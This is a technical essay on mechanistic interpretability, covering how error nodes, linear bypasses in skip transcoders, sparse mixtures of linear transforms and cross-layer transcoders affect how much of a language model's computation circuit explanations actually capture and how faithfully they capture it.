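The range here, from 0.58 to 0.87, is much wider than the range between the four Qwen dictionaries, so a completeness score means little unless researchers also report how much they pruned. Published diagrams are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand into a few boxes and leave out others, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a sum. They do not score these diagrams, because the omitted parts are often necessary but uninteresting. The scores apply to a larger graph than the one most readers see.

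Frozen attention causes a different gap, which isn't counted as error. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally". The model attended to that earlier token because it also followed "Aunt". Attention does this matching, but the local replacement model takes the attention pattern as given, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended there.

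A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended gives a similar result. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter B in front of 1945 but does not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Such a graph could in principle have a replacement score near 1 and still omit all the reasoning that a researcher wanted to explain.

Interventions on features also give some evidence that they carry only part of a signal. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a Texas step in Gemma 2 2B like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their normal strength. Setting the Texas features to zero would remove the Texas signal if they carried all of it, but cancelling the signal would take a factor of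 −4 if they carried only a fifth.

That fraction is an illustration, not an estimate, because a weaker intervention might also have worked. But Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal strength, and they suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes.

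### Removing the error nodes from one circuit

A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, examined the error nodes in one sparse feature circuit that Marks and colleagues had published. The model was Gemma 2 2B, and the task was again agreement across a relative clause. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the verb must agree with "girls". At the last word, a series of residual-stream error nodes were strongly connected to one another in the layers leading up to a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. The team suspected that these nodes contained intermediate steps in computing that feature.

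They first found a problem with their measurements. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, they calculated a faithfulness score on each of 50,538 prompts, and the scores averaged 0.83. But some individual scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1. These came mostly from prompts on which the full model barely preferred the correct verb, so the denominator m(M) − m(∅) was close to zero. If m is 0.6 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 1.0 for the circuit under test, the score is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Adding that prompt to nine that each score 0.5 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.95.

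The team then kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the correct verb, and the average fell to 0.53. Few individual prompts were close to that average, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the other half.

Some of the drop may reflect the change of prompts, since the filter discarded two thirds of the data and kept the prompts on which the model was most confident. The problem also does not necessarily affect the scores that Marks and colleagues published. They define m(C), m(M) and m(∅) as averages over the dataset, so a few prompts with tiny denominators cannot dominate. The team made no claim about those scores, partly because it had selected its nodes with a different estimate.

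In the main experiment, which used the filtered prompts and the full model, the team replaced the residual-stream error nodes at the last word with their averages in every layer except the final two. The circuit faithfulness score fell to 0.13. The team then left the error nodes at their averages and restored selected features to their normal values. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 raised the score to roughly 0.75–0.9, depending on the variant. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

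No single error node was responsible for the damage. Ablating the error nodes in short runs of layers before layer 10 left the score between 0.8 and 1, while ablating those in layers 11 to 18 together lowered it to about 0.3. Ablating error nodes across eight consecutive layers generally did more harm than ablating feature nodes with a larger total estimated effect. The method scores error nodes one at a time when it builds a circuit, so it can understate their combined effect.

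Restoring the features at layers 18 and 19 would help no matter what had gone wrong earlier, because they already represent much of what the model needs to choose the verb. The restoration result shows that the damage passes largely through those features, but not what information the error nodes contained. The team acknowledged that a successful restoration would not confirm its hypothesis, since other routes through the error nodes might exist.

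### What might the error nodes contain?

The team's preferred explanation was cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary superposition packs many concepts into one layer. In cross-layer superposition, a network also spreads one concept's representation over several layers, each adding a piece to the residual stream.

Suppose the complete feature points along (1, 1, 1), and three layers add (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in turn. The cosine similarity between the running sum and the complete feature is 0.58 after one layer, 0.82 after two and 1 after three. An SAE trained on the third layer can learn the feature easily. SAEs on the earlier layers receive only fragments of it, which may be too small or too hard to interpret to be included in the dictionary, and so end up in the residual.

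The experiment fits this idea only loosely. The team had expected one feature to restore the score, but it took about 25, and even those restored it only partly. To test the idea directly, they tried to train a crosscoder, a dictionary learned from several layers at once. Many of its features never became active, and they abandoned the attempt.

A simpler and still plausible explanation is that the residuals contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. A signal stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it, so SAEs at successive layers have to reconstruct much the same signal, and their failures are not independent. This makes it less odd than the team thought that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss features for such a common grammatical task. Engels and colleagues found a related pattern at a single layer, where SAEs of different sizes tended to make their largest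 errors on the same tokens.

The team also considered redundant features as an explanation. These would be left over from mechanisms the model learned early in training and later supplemented with better ones. The team thought this somewhat more likely than ordinary missing features, although ablating the error nodes did more damage than they would expect from losing a side mechanism.

In the online discussion, a reader suggested that removing the error nodes could disrupt the model even if they contain no features. Without its residual, an activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. One of the study's authors found this plausible but replied that it did not explain another result. When researchers replace only the error nodes with those from the run on the other sentence of a pair, the model shifts towards that sentence's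 verb. The error nodes must therefore contain some information about the particular sentence. The reader agreed that this weakened the objection, but thought both effects might contribute.

The evidence from zero ablation is mixed. Setting the error nodes to zero should produce stranger activations than setting them to their averages, and over short runs of layers it did more damage. But in the main experiment, to the team's surprise, restoring features worked better with zeros than with averages, and restoring 100 features at layers 16 to 19 brought the score back to 1.0.

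The reader suggested splitting each residual into the linear and nonlinear parts that Engels and colleagues defined, and testing them separately. If the model needs only the nonlinear part, the more likely explanation is that the residual keeps activations within their normal range. If the model needs the linear part, the error nodes probably contain features that the SAEs missed.

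## What does a linear bypass carry, and does it count as explained?

Error nodes mark the places where an explanation falls short. A linear bypass can leave just as much signal unlabelled without adding to the error, because its output is part of the reconstruction. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a bypass to the transcoder and called the result a skip transcoder:

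ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b.

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the predicted output. TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets the others to zero, and W_dec contains the features' output vectors. The bypass is W_skip, a matrix that multiplies the whole input on every token and is not subject to the limit on active features.

Training starts with W_dec and W_skip at zero and b at the average MLP output, so the skip transcoder first predicts the average for every input. The features and the bypass then learn together, with squared error as the only objective. This objective does not favour using a feature to explain a signal that the bypass can reproduce equally well.

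### Why a few active features are not enough

The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in which its output can move. Suppose that 32 features are active, with encoder vectors eᵢ and decoder vectors vᵢ. If the input changes by a small amount Δx that leaves the same features active, the prediction of a plain transcoder changes by

v₁(e₁ · Δx) + v₂(e₂ · Δx) + … + v₃₂(e₃₂ · Δx).

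The output can change only along combinations of the 32 decoder vectors, so the rank is at most 32. A change in x that is perpendicular to all 32 encoder vectors has no effect. Activations in Pythia-160M have 768 entries, which leaves at least 736 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting the prediction. The original MLP is much less restricted. Paulo and colleagues point out that an MLP built from simple threshold neurons applies a relatively high-rank linear map to all inputs that switch on the same neurons.

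In an extreme case, an MLP only copies its input, whose 768 entries are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A transcoder with one feature for each sign of each entry could reproduce the 32 entries largest in magnitude, which contain about 25% of the variance on average. A bypass equal to the identity matrix would reproduce the whole input without any features. In a real skip transcoder, the bypass applies the same high-rank map to every input, and the active features add an input-dependent correction of rank 32 or less.

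Some neurons in real MLPs may behave linearly on ordinary text. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on any data where its input is always positive. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note in *Contravariance Theory*, which is about comparing networks with brains, that such a neuron can be absorbed into the neighbouring linear part of the network. A bypass could replace it exactly on that data. On unusual text that pushed the input below zero, the neuron would output zero but the bypass would keep transmitting.

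### What a bypass improves

Paulo and colleagues compared the two designs on Pythia-160M, using 32,768 features with 32 active at a time. Replacing the MLP raised the model's loss by 1.23% with the plain transcoder and by 0.73% with the skip transcoder. The features were about equally interpretable. In two automated tests, a language model used a written explanation of a feature to recognise where the feature was active. Its accuracy was 86.4% with the bypass and 85.4% without it on the first test, and 80.9% and 78.7% on the second.

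With 64 active features, loss increased by 0.59% with the bypass and 1.46% without it. The plain transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which is odd and suggests that the results vary between training runs. For the larger models, Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders only with SAEs, so the direct evidence for the bypass comes from one small model. They did not examine what the bypass carried and left that to future work.

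Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection covers newer models. McDougall and colleagues trained its transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with and without a bypass. At the same number of active features, the bypass lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for both kinds.

They also argue that a bypass improves the features. An MLP may pass on signals that earlier layers have already computed, perhaps after rotating them into new directions. A plain transcoder needs features to represent these signals. If a bypass carries them instead, the features can be reserved for what is "genuinely new or nonlinear". This is plausible, but a lower FVU does not confirm it, because the FVU would also fall if the bypass carried part of a new computation.

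Lowering the FVU may not bring the model's predictions closer to the original model's. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a bypass to their linearly corrected neurons, the FVU fell further, but the predictions matched the original model's no better. The extra variance the bypass explained had little bearing on what the model did in that experiment. This result need not conflict with the lower loss on Pythia-160M, where the transcoder had no other linear correction.

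### What a linear map can and cannot compute

A linear map can copy a signal, rescale it, rotate it into another direction, or add several signals together, but it cannot compute a conjunction. Let a be 1 when a prompt asks for a capital and b be 1 when it concerns Texas, and suppose the output should be 1 only when a and b are both 1. A linear map with a constant has the form w₁a + w₂b + c. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so c is 0. It must also be 0 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ are 0. The output is then 0 even when both inputs are 1, when it should be 1.

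A linear map can still explain much of a conjunction's variance. If a and b are each on half the time, independently, the best linear fit is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4. It predicts 0.75 when both are on, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. A bypass fitted to an MLP that computed this conjunction would therefore absorb much of a nonlinear computation, as well as signals that already existed. If each input is instead on with probability p, the best linear fit explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance, which is only about 2% when p is 0.01. Bypasses should therefore absorb little of the conjunctions between rare concepts.

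A chain of linear maps is linear, so bypasses in successive layers still cannot compute a conjunction by themselves, but they can prepare one for a later layer. Suppose a bypass writes a + b along a single direction. A later ReLU neuron that subtracts 1 from this sum will output 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The later layer computes the conjunction, and a transcoder may have a feature for it there. But the bypass computed the sum, and no feature represents that.

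### Less residual, but less that is named

The following shares are invented, and they assume that the parts do not overlap.

| | Features | Bypass | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transcoder | 70% | None | 30% |
| Skip transcoder | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Adding the bypass halves the residual, but it also reduces the share that passes through features from 70% to 60%. Of the 25 points that the bypass carries, 15 come from the residual and 10 from the features. If a paper reported only the FVU, readers would see an improvement from 0.30 to 0.15 but could not tell that the features' share had fallen.

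In practice, the shares of variance are harder to separate because the features and the bypass receive the same input, so their outputs can be correlated. If the two outputs have variances of 40 and 25 and a correlation of 0.3, their sum has a variance of 84, and the extra 19 comes from the correlation and can't be assigned to either part alone.

Path analysts call influence that skips the named intermediate steps a direct effect, and they report it as a path, never as error. In Blau and Duncan's model, the direct effect of the father's occupation might work through family contacts or money, which the model does not include. It is still separate from the disturbance because its cause and outcome are both named variables.

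A bypass only partly meets this standard. The direct effect is one number relating two named variables, whereas a bypass in Pythia-160M has 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers and takes the entire activation as input, including whatever earlier dictionaries did not explain. Researchers might treat it in one of three ways.

One option is to count a bypass's contribution as explained, as the FVU does. The argument for this is that the researcher knows the bypass matrix exactly, and it is the same for every input. If an MLP were linear, a bypass would completely describe that layer's computation, but it would not identify the signals passing through. This weakness is clearest for an SAE, which is trained to reconstruct its own input. With the identity matrix as its bypass, an SAE would reach an FVU of 0 without explaining anything.

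The choice of target matters for skip transcoders too. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to the bypass makes a skip transcoder predict the whole residual stream after the MLP instead of the MLP's output alone. The absolute error stays the same. If that error is 15% of the variance of the MLP's output, and the residual stream has five times as much variance as that output, the FVU falls from 15% to 3% even though the transcoder explains no more of the MLP than before.

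**Counting a linear bypass's signal as unexplained** prevents the bypass from improving a score without adding labels. But this is too strict when the signal has a known origin. If a "Texas" feature writes to the residual stream, and the bypass rotates its signal into a direction that a later "Austin" feature reads, both ends of the connection have labels. Transformers also carry signals unchanged from layer to layer through the residual stream, and nobody counts that copying as error.

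A researcher can **decompose the bypass**, either by dividing its output according to where the signal came from or by dividing the matrix itself into smaller parts. Dividing by source comes closest to the path analyst's convention, in which a connection counts as explained if it runs between named variables. It is the most defensible of the three treatments for a claim about which features influence which, but it doesn't show what happens to the signal on the way.

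### How circuit tracing scores the bypass

Attribution graphs already divide the signal by source. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues has no node for a bypass, and its error nodes exclude the bypass's contribution, so that contribution can appear only in the edges between nodes.

A bypass in a layer between two features adds a second route alongside the direct connection that Dunefsky and colleagues calculated. Suppose the first feature has strength 2 and decoder vector (1, 0), the later feature has encoder vector (0.2, 1), and the bypass turns (1, 0) into (0, 0.5). The direct connection contributes the strength times the dot product of the two vectors, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The bypass route contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the graph combines the two routes into a single arrow with a weight of 1.4, a reader cannot see that most of the influence went through the bypass.

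Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe this as giving each feature "effective decoders" in later layers. They also explain that the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that does not originate in error nodes, credits the bypass only for the part of its output that comes from earlier features. The part that comes from earlier errors lowers the score, whereas the squared reconstruction error credits the bypass for both parts.

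In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the bypass's 25 points come from earlier features and 5 from earlier errors. The three treatments then give different results:

| Treatment | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole bypass as explained | 85% | 15% |
| Count the whole bypass as unexplained | 60% | 40% |
| Divide it by source | 80% | 20% |
| Plain transcoder, for comparison | 70% | 30% |

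By source, the skip transcoder is better than the plain one as long as more than 10 of the 25 points come from features. Below that, its lower FVU would hide a loss. (Replacement scores measure influence on the final output and not variance in one layer, so they would not equal these percentages.)

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found such a gap between the two measures when they trained transcoders on GPT-2 and scored them on 260 prompts. At the same number of active features, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones, but generally had worse replacement scores unless very few features were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, the bypass brought a net benefit, but skip transcoders still had worse replacement scores than plain ones with equal reconstruction error.

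Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that bypasses pass on errors from earlier layers and amplify their effect. This would help explain why skip transcoders fell short of CLTs, since a bypass applies the same matrix to features and errors, while a CLT's later decoders carry only features. But the researchers did not establish the cause, and they list the shortfall as an open question.

McDougall and colleagues got a more favourable result with Gemma 3 1B. The bypass reduced the number of features needed to reach a given share of the total influence in an attribution graph, for both transcoders and CLTs. Their published comparison uses a single prompt, which ends in the middle of an abbreviation for "National Data Authority". It also does not measure the share of influence that originates in errors, which can rise even when the graph concentrates its influence in fewer features. The GPT-2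 experiment is the better test of how much a graph explains, but the Llama result shows that its conclusion does not hold for every model.

In another GPT-2 experiment, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skip transcoders can imitate a model better while their graphs explain less. They replaced all the MLPs at once with skip transcoders, then trained the transcoders further to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The FVU barely rose, from 0.226 to 0.23, and the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. That drop is small, and a different balance between the training objectives might have avoided it.

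Even when dividing influence by source gives a perfect replacement score, the signal may go from a known origin to the answer without passing through any named step. If every MLP were linear and had a perfect bypass, all the influence would run from the prompt to the output without error, and the score would be 1 even if no features were active.

### Dividing the matrix into parts

Paulo and colleagues suggest interpreting the bypass by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

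W_skip = σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads the input along one direction, rᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and writes it along another direction, uᵢ. A researcher could try to label the parts that have the largest σᵢ, much as they would label features. If a few parts accounted for most of the bypass's output, the bypass could be described as a short list of connections.

The decomposition may mix several concepts in one singular vector, because it requires the read directions to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise the write directions, whereas the concepts in a network overlap. It may also not be unique. In a pure rotation, every σᵢ is 1, so any set of perpendicular read directions works equally well. The method is therefore least informative about rotation, which is one of the main jobs that McDougall and colleagues expect a bypass to do.

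A more radical approach replaces both the features and the single bypass with many small linear maps, only a few of which are active at a time. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, call this design a MOLT. Its prediction is

ŷ = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx.

Each term is a transform. The vector eₜ and threshold bₜ determine when the transform is active, φ converts the result into a strength, and the matrix UₜVₜ determines what the transform does to the input. The bypass of a skip transcoder resembles one high-rank transform that is always active. In a MOLT, researchers can at least ask which text each linear transform operates on. For example, one transform was active on full stops and another on text in Spanish.

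Lindsey, Chen and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same number of active units, MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error. Even the smallest MOLT did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. But this comparison counts a transform and a feature as one active unit each, although the transforms had ranks from 32 to 512, averaging about 83, and each transcoder feature is a rank-1 map. The same number of active units therefore gave MOLTs far more flexibility to fit the MLP.

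They also compared Jacobians, the matrices that show how each entry of a layer's output responds to a small change in each entry of its input. On Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the Jacobians of MOLTs were substantially more similar to the MLP's than those of transcoders were. A likely reason is that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it replaced, where 1 would mean a perfect match up to scale.

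It is easier to label when a transform is active than what it does. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues first looked for the pairs of SAE features that each transform connected most strongly, but found the results hard to interpret. They had more success with attribution graphs, in which they marked each arrow with the transforms that carried the signal. A combined arrow through a bypass leaves out this information.

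Some of the marked arrows made sense, but many ran through transforms that responded to common words such as "is" or "Assistant", whose role was unclear. Others explained nothing further. For example, a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The work is preliminary, and it replaces one large unlabelled matrix with many smaller ones that researchers can only partly label.

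MOLTs might eventually help with reconstruction residuals too. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out that an SAE's error at one layer can be rewritten as a sum of terms, each pairing a feature from the previous layer with a transform. A concept too rare to have its own feature might be a common feature combined with a common transform. They had not yet tried this when they published the method.

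## Can an explanation leave little over and still be wrong?

Two structural equation models can leave identical residuals and still differ on what causes what. Social scientists call these equivalent models. *Testing Model Nesting and Equivalence* (Bentler and Satorra, 2010) quotes a definition by which such models imply the same covariances whatever the data, and so have the same residuals, chi-square and fit indices. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore cannot favour one over the other.

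### Different arrows with the same fit

In Bentler and Satorra's example, three variables have variances of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5. The covariance is 0.94 between variables 1 and 2, 0.65 between 2 and 3, and 1.03 between 1 and 3.

Suppose the variables form a chain, in which variable 1 affects variable 2 and variable 2 affects variable 3. The slopes are 0.94/2.0 = 0.47 and 0.65/1.8 = 0.36, so the implied covariance between variables 1 and 3 is 2.0 × 0.47 × 0.36 = 0.34. Now suppose they form a fork, in which variable 2 affects both variable 1 and variable 3. The slopes are 0.94/1.8 = 0.52 and 0.65/1.8 = 0.36, so the implied covariance is 1.8 × 0.52 × 0.36, which is also 0.34.

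| | Chain (1 → 2 → 3) | Fork (1 ← 2 → 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Implied covariance of 1 and 3 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Residual covariance of 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Effect on 3 of raising 1 by one unit | 0.17 | 0 |

The two models fit these data equally badly. If the observed covariance had been 0.34, both would have fitted perfectly. An experiment that changed variable 1 or variable 2 could distinguish them.

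Equivalence is harder to spot in large models, so Bentler and Satorra propose a test that needs only standard software. The researcher fits the first model to the data, then fits the second model to the covariances that the first one implies. If the second fit is perfect and the degrees of freedom are equal, the models are equivalent.

In 1993 MacCallum and three colleagues examined 53 published applications and found that equivalent models routinely existed, often in large numbers, and that researchers almost always ignored them. They looked more closely at three of the applications, where the alternatives often made substantive sense as explanations of the data.

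### Networks that behave alike but compute differently

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a similar problem in neural networks. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed causal tests of whether their steps matched the network's internal states.

Training does not guarantee a single mechanism either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then searched each network for the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer. They tested units by replacing their activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changed to match that input. The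 smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

He and colleagues also constructed two networks, one with feedback and one without, that had the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of input–output trials could distinguish them. But recording a single internal unit gave expected odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduced this to about four trials.

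Interpretability researchers can make such recordings and can also intervene. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate the variables of a neural network with perfect precision, unlike those of the weather, a brain or an economy. This lets them test an explanation's mechanistic faithfulness, meaning whether it describes the mechanism the model uses and not just one that gives the same outputs.

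### A transcoder feature with no counterpart in the model

A toy model by Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can fail this test. The original model takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Each entry of an ordinary input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the original neurons. Olah then made about 5% of the inputs a single repeated point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on p and wrote p to the output:

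p × ReLU(c(p · x) − b),

where c and b are constants. The original model has no special treatment for p, so the memorisation took place only in the transcoder.

The sparsity penalty favours this feature. The true mechanism needs three active features to process p, one for each entry that equals 1, whereas the memorising feature can process p alone. Since p makes up 5% of the data, memorising it reduces the average number of active features per input by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The resulting reduction in the loss is proportional to both the frequency of p and the strength of the penalty, which fits Olah's finding that the product of the two controls whether the feature forms.

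An invented version with three entries and no negative numbers shows how the residual can miss the error. The true function now returns its input unchanged. Suppose that every training input either has a single non-zero entry, between 0 and 1, or is p = (1, 1, 1), and that the transcoder has four features:

- ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which writes to the first entry, and two more of the same form for the second and third entries.
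- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes to all three entries.

The output is exactly right on every training input, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0. Only one feature is active at a time. But on the new input (1, 1, 0), no feature is active, and the output is (0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

Olah considers this a more serious problem for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE feature for p would describe what an activation contains, which is legitimate even if it is not the most useful description. A transcoder feature is supposed to describe how the layer computes its output, and here that description is false.

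### Jacobian matching

The Jacobian, which records how each output responds to a small change in each input, exposes the error even on the training data. At p in the invented example, the two Jacobians are:

| | Response to x₁ | Response to x₂ | Response to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, each output | 1 for the first output, 0 for the others | 1 for the second, 0 for the others | 1 for the third, 0 for the others |
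| Transcoder, each output | 1 for all three | 1 for all three | 1 for all three |

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖².

In this example six entries differ by 1, so the term equals 6 at p even though the reconstruction there is perfect. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take a great deal of computation, so Olah compares how the two matrices act on random vectors, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, adding this term removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three entries of p remained slightly rotated.

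Olah describes the work as very preliminary and identifies two difficulties. First, a transcoder could match the Jacobian using features with large weights and very negative biases (constants added to a feature's input). These features are barely active, so they add little to some sparsity penalties, but they contribute large gradients. A penalty that comes closer to counting active features reduces this problem.

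Second, a perfect match may be the wrong goal if the model uses superposition. Suppose the model spreads one feature over ten neurons, which also help represent other concepts. When the feature is active, we would expect the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A good explanation should leave those nine out.

Jacobian comparisons in language models also suggest that an explanation can leave a smaller residual without being more faithful. In the work on mixtures of linear transforms, Lindsey and colleagues found that larger transcoders' Jacobians seemed to match the MLP's less well, although larger dictionaries generally leave smaller residuals.

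Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B and investigated which features accounted for it. Some transcoder features closely match a single neuron in the original MLP. These features alone reached the same similarity as the whole transcoder, while all the others together reached only about 0.05.

The neuron-like features were also more stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starting values, and at most dictionary sizes, the majority of features that reappeared were neuron-like. In a dictionary of one million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, which is close to the 20,480 that the MLP itself would supply if each neuron counted once for positive and once for negative activations.

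Many of the remaining features may therefore reduce the residual without describing how the MLP works. Some are still useful because they represent concepts, such as particular pairs of words, that no single neuron isolates. The Jacobian measures only responses to very small changes, so a feature could match the MLP poorly on this test and still predict the effect of a larger intervention.

### The constraint from matching every layer

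Olah argues, as do Ameisen and colleagues, that training transcoders on every layer limits how far their mechanisms can diverge from the model's. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same list in different ways, but if their memory must also match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Similarly, plain transcoders must reproduce each MLP's output, and each transcoder has only one nonlinear step to do it in.

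This is a good reason to trust a set of plain transcoders more than a model trained only to copy the final answer. But the absolute-value example shows that a mechanism can be wrong within a single layer. The constraint is also weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because a feature in an early layer can contribute to the output of every later MLP.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

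One group of researchers built a two-layer network by hand to see whether a CLT would preserve its steps. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and the output should be 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer combines the results as ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). Plain transcoders learned both steps. The CLT also reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on a different one of the four input combinations that should produce a 1, and wrote the answer straight to the second layer's output.

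In the original network, the inputs determine the comparisons, which determine the answer, as in a chain. In the CLT, the inputs determine the comparisons and the answer separately, as in a fork. The two agree on all 16 possible inputs. But if a researcher sets e, f, g and h to zero while keeping the inputs the same, the original network always outputs 0, whereas the CLT has no second-layer features through which the change could affect its answer.

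The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalizes having an active feature write to another layer less than activating a second feature there. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, have a total length of 4. If a CLT only limits the number of active features, writing to extra layers doesn't count toward that limit.

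The researchers also found signs of this in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while plain transcoders trained in the same way had a similar number in each. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas the contribution from plain transcoders built up steadily through the network.

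The two designs gave different explanations of how Gemma completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The plain transcoders' graph included late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and, in a made-up licence, shifted it from present-tense verbs towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT's graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorised the text.

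Nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, so the plain transcoders might have added a step that the model does not take. The suppression experiment makes this less likely, since it shows that these features affect the prediction. The explanation based on the penalty is also uncertain, because a reader who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a separate penalty for each layer's decoder vector saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

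Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a possible example in their own work. In the Copenhagen analogy, plain transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the city and country features reinforced each other over several layers. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does not show this interaction, so the CLT is unfaithful if the interaction also happens in the original model.

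This complicates the earlier comparison of replacement scores, 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for plain transcoders, because the CLT's advantage came mainly from shorter paths. The CLT may have shortened some paths by merging repeated copies of one signal, as intended, and others by skipping real steps. Where it skipped real steps, a higher score goes with a less accurate explanation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two public CLTs. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers might also not resemble any single neuron.

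### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether their attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in the features downstream. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so the graph was fairly good at identifying the stronger effects but may not have predicted their size. The comparison also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

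Some of this agreement is almost automatic. Both the graph and the experiment use frozen attention patterns, so a direct arrow from feature A to feature B represents a fixed linear connection, and suppressing A is nearly certain to affect B as predicted. Testing indirect effects is more informative. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A should also weaken C.

In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the original model with the local replacement model, whose error nodes make every activation match the original's on the unperturbed prompt. They applied corresponding perturbations to both models at a single token and measured how later activations changed. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

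These two numbers are consistent with each other. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times their squared length. The replacement model's response was therefore probably about the right size but partly in the wrong direction. The model had no residual on the original prompt, yet it was already this inaccurate one layer after an intervention.

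The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, while its size could become very wrong. Larger dictionaries did worse on size and slightly worse on direction, despite lower reconstruction error. Plain transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so this test did not show that CLTs were clearly less faithful.

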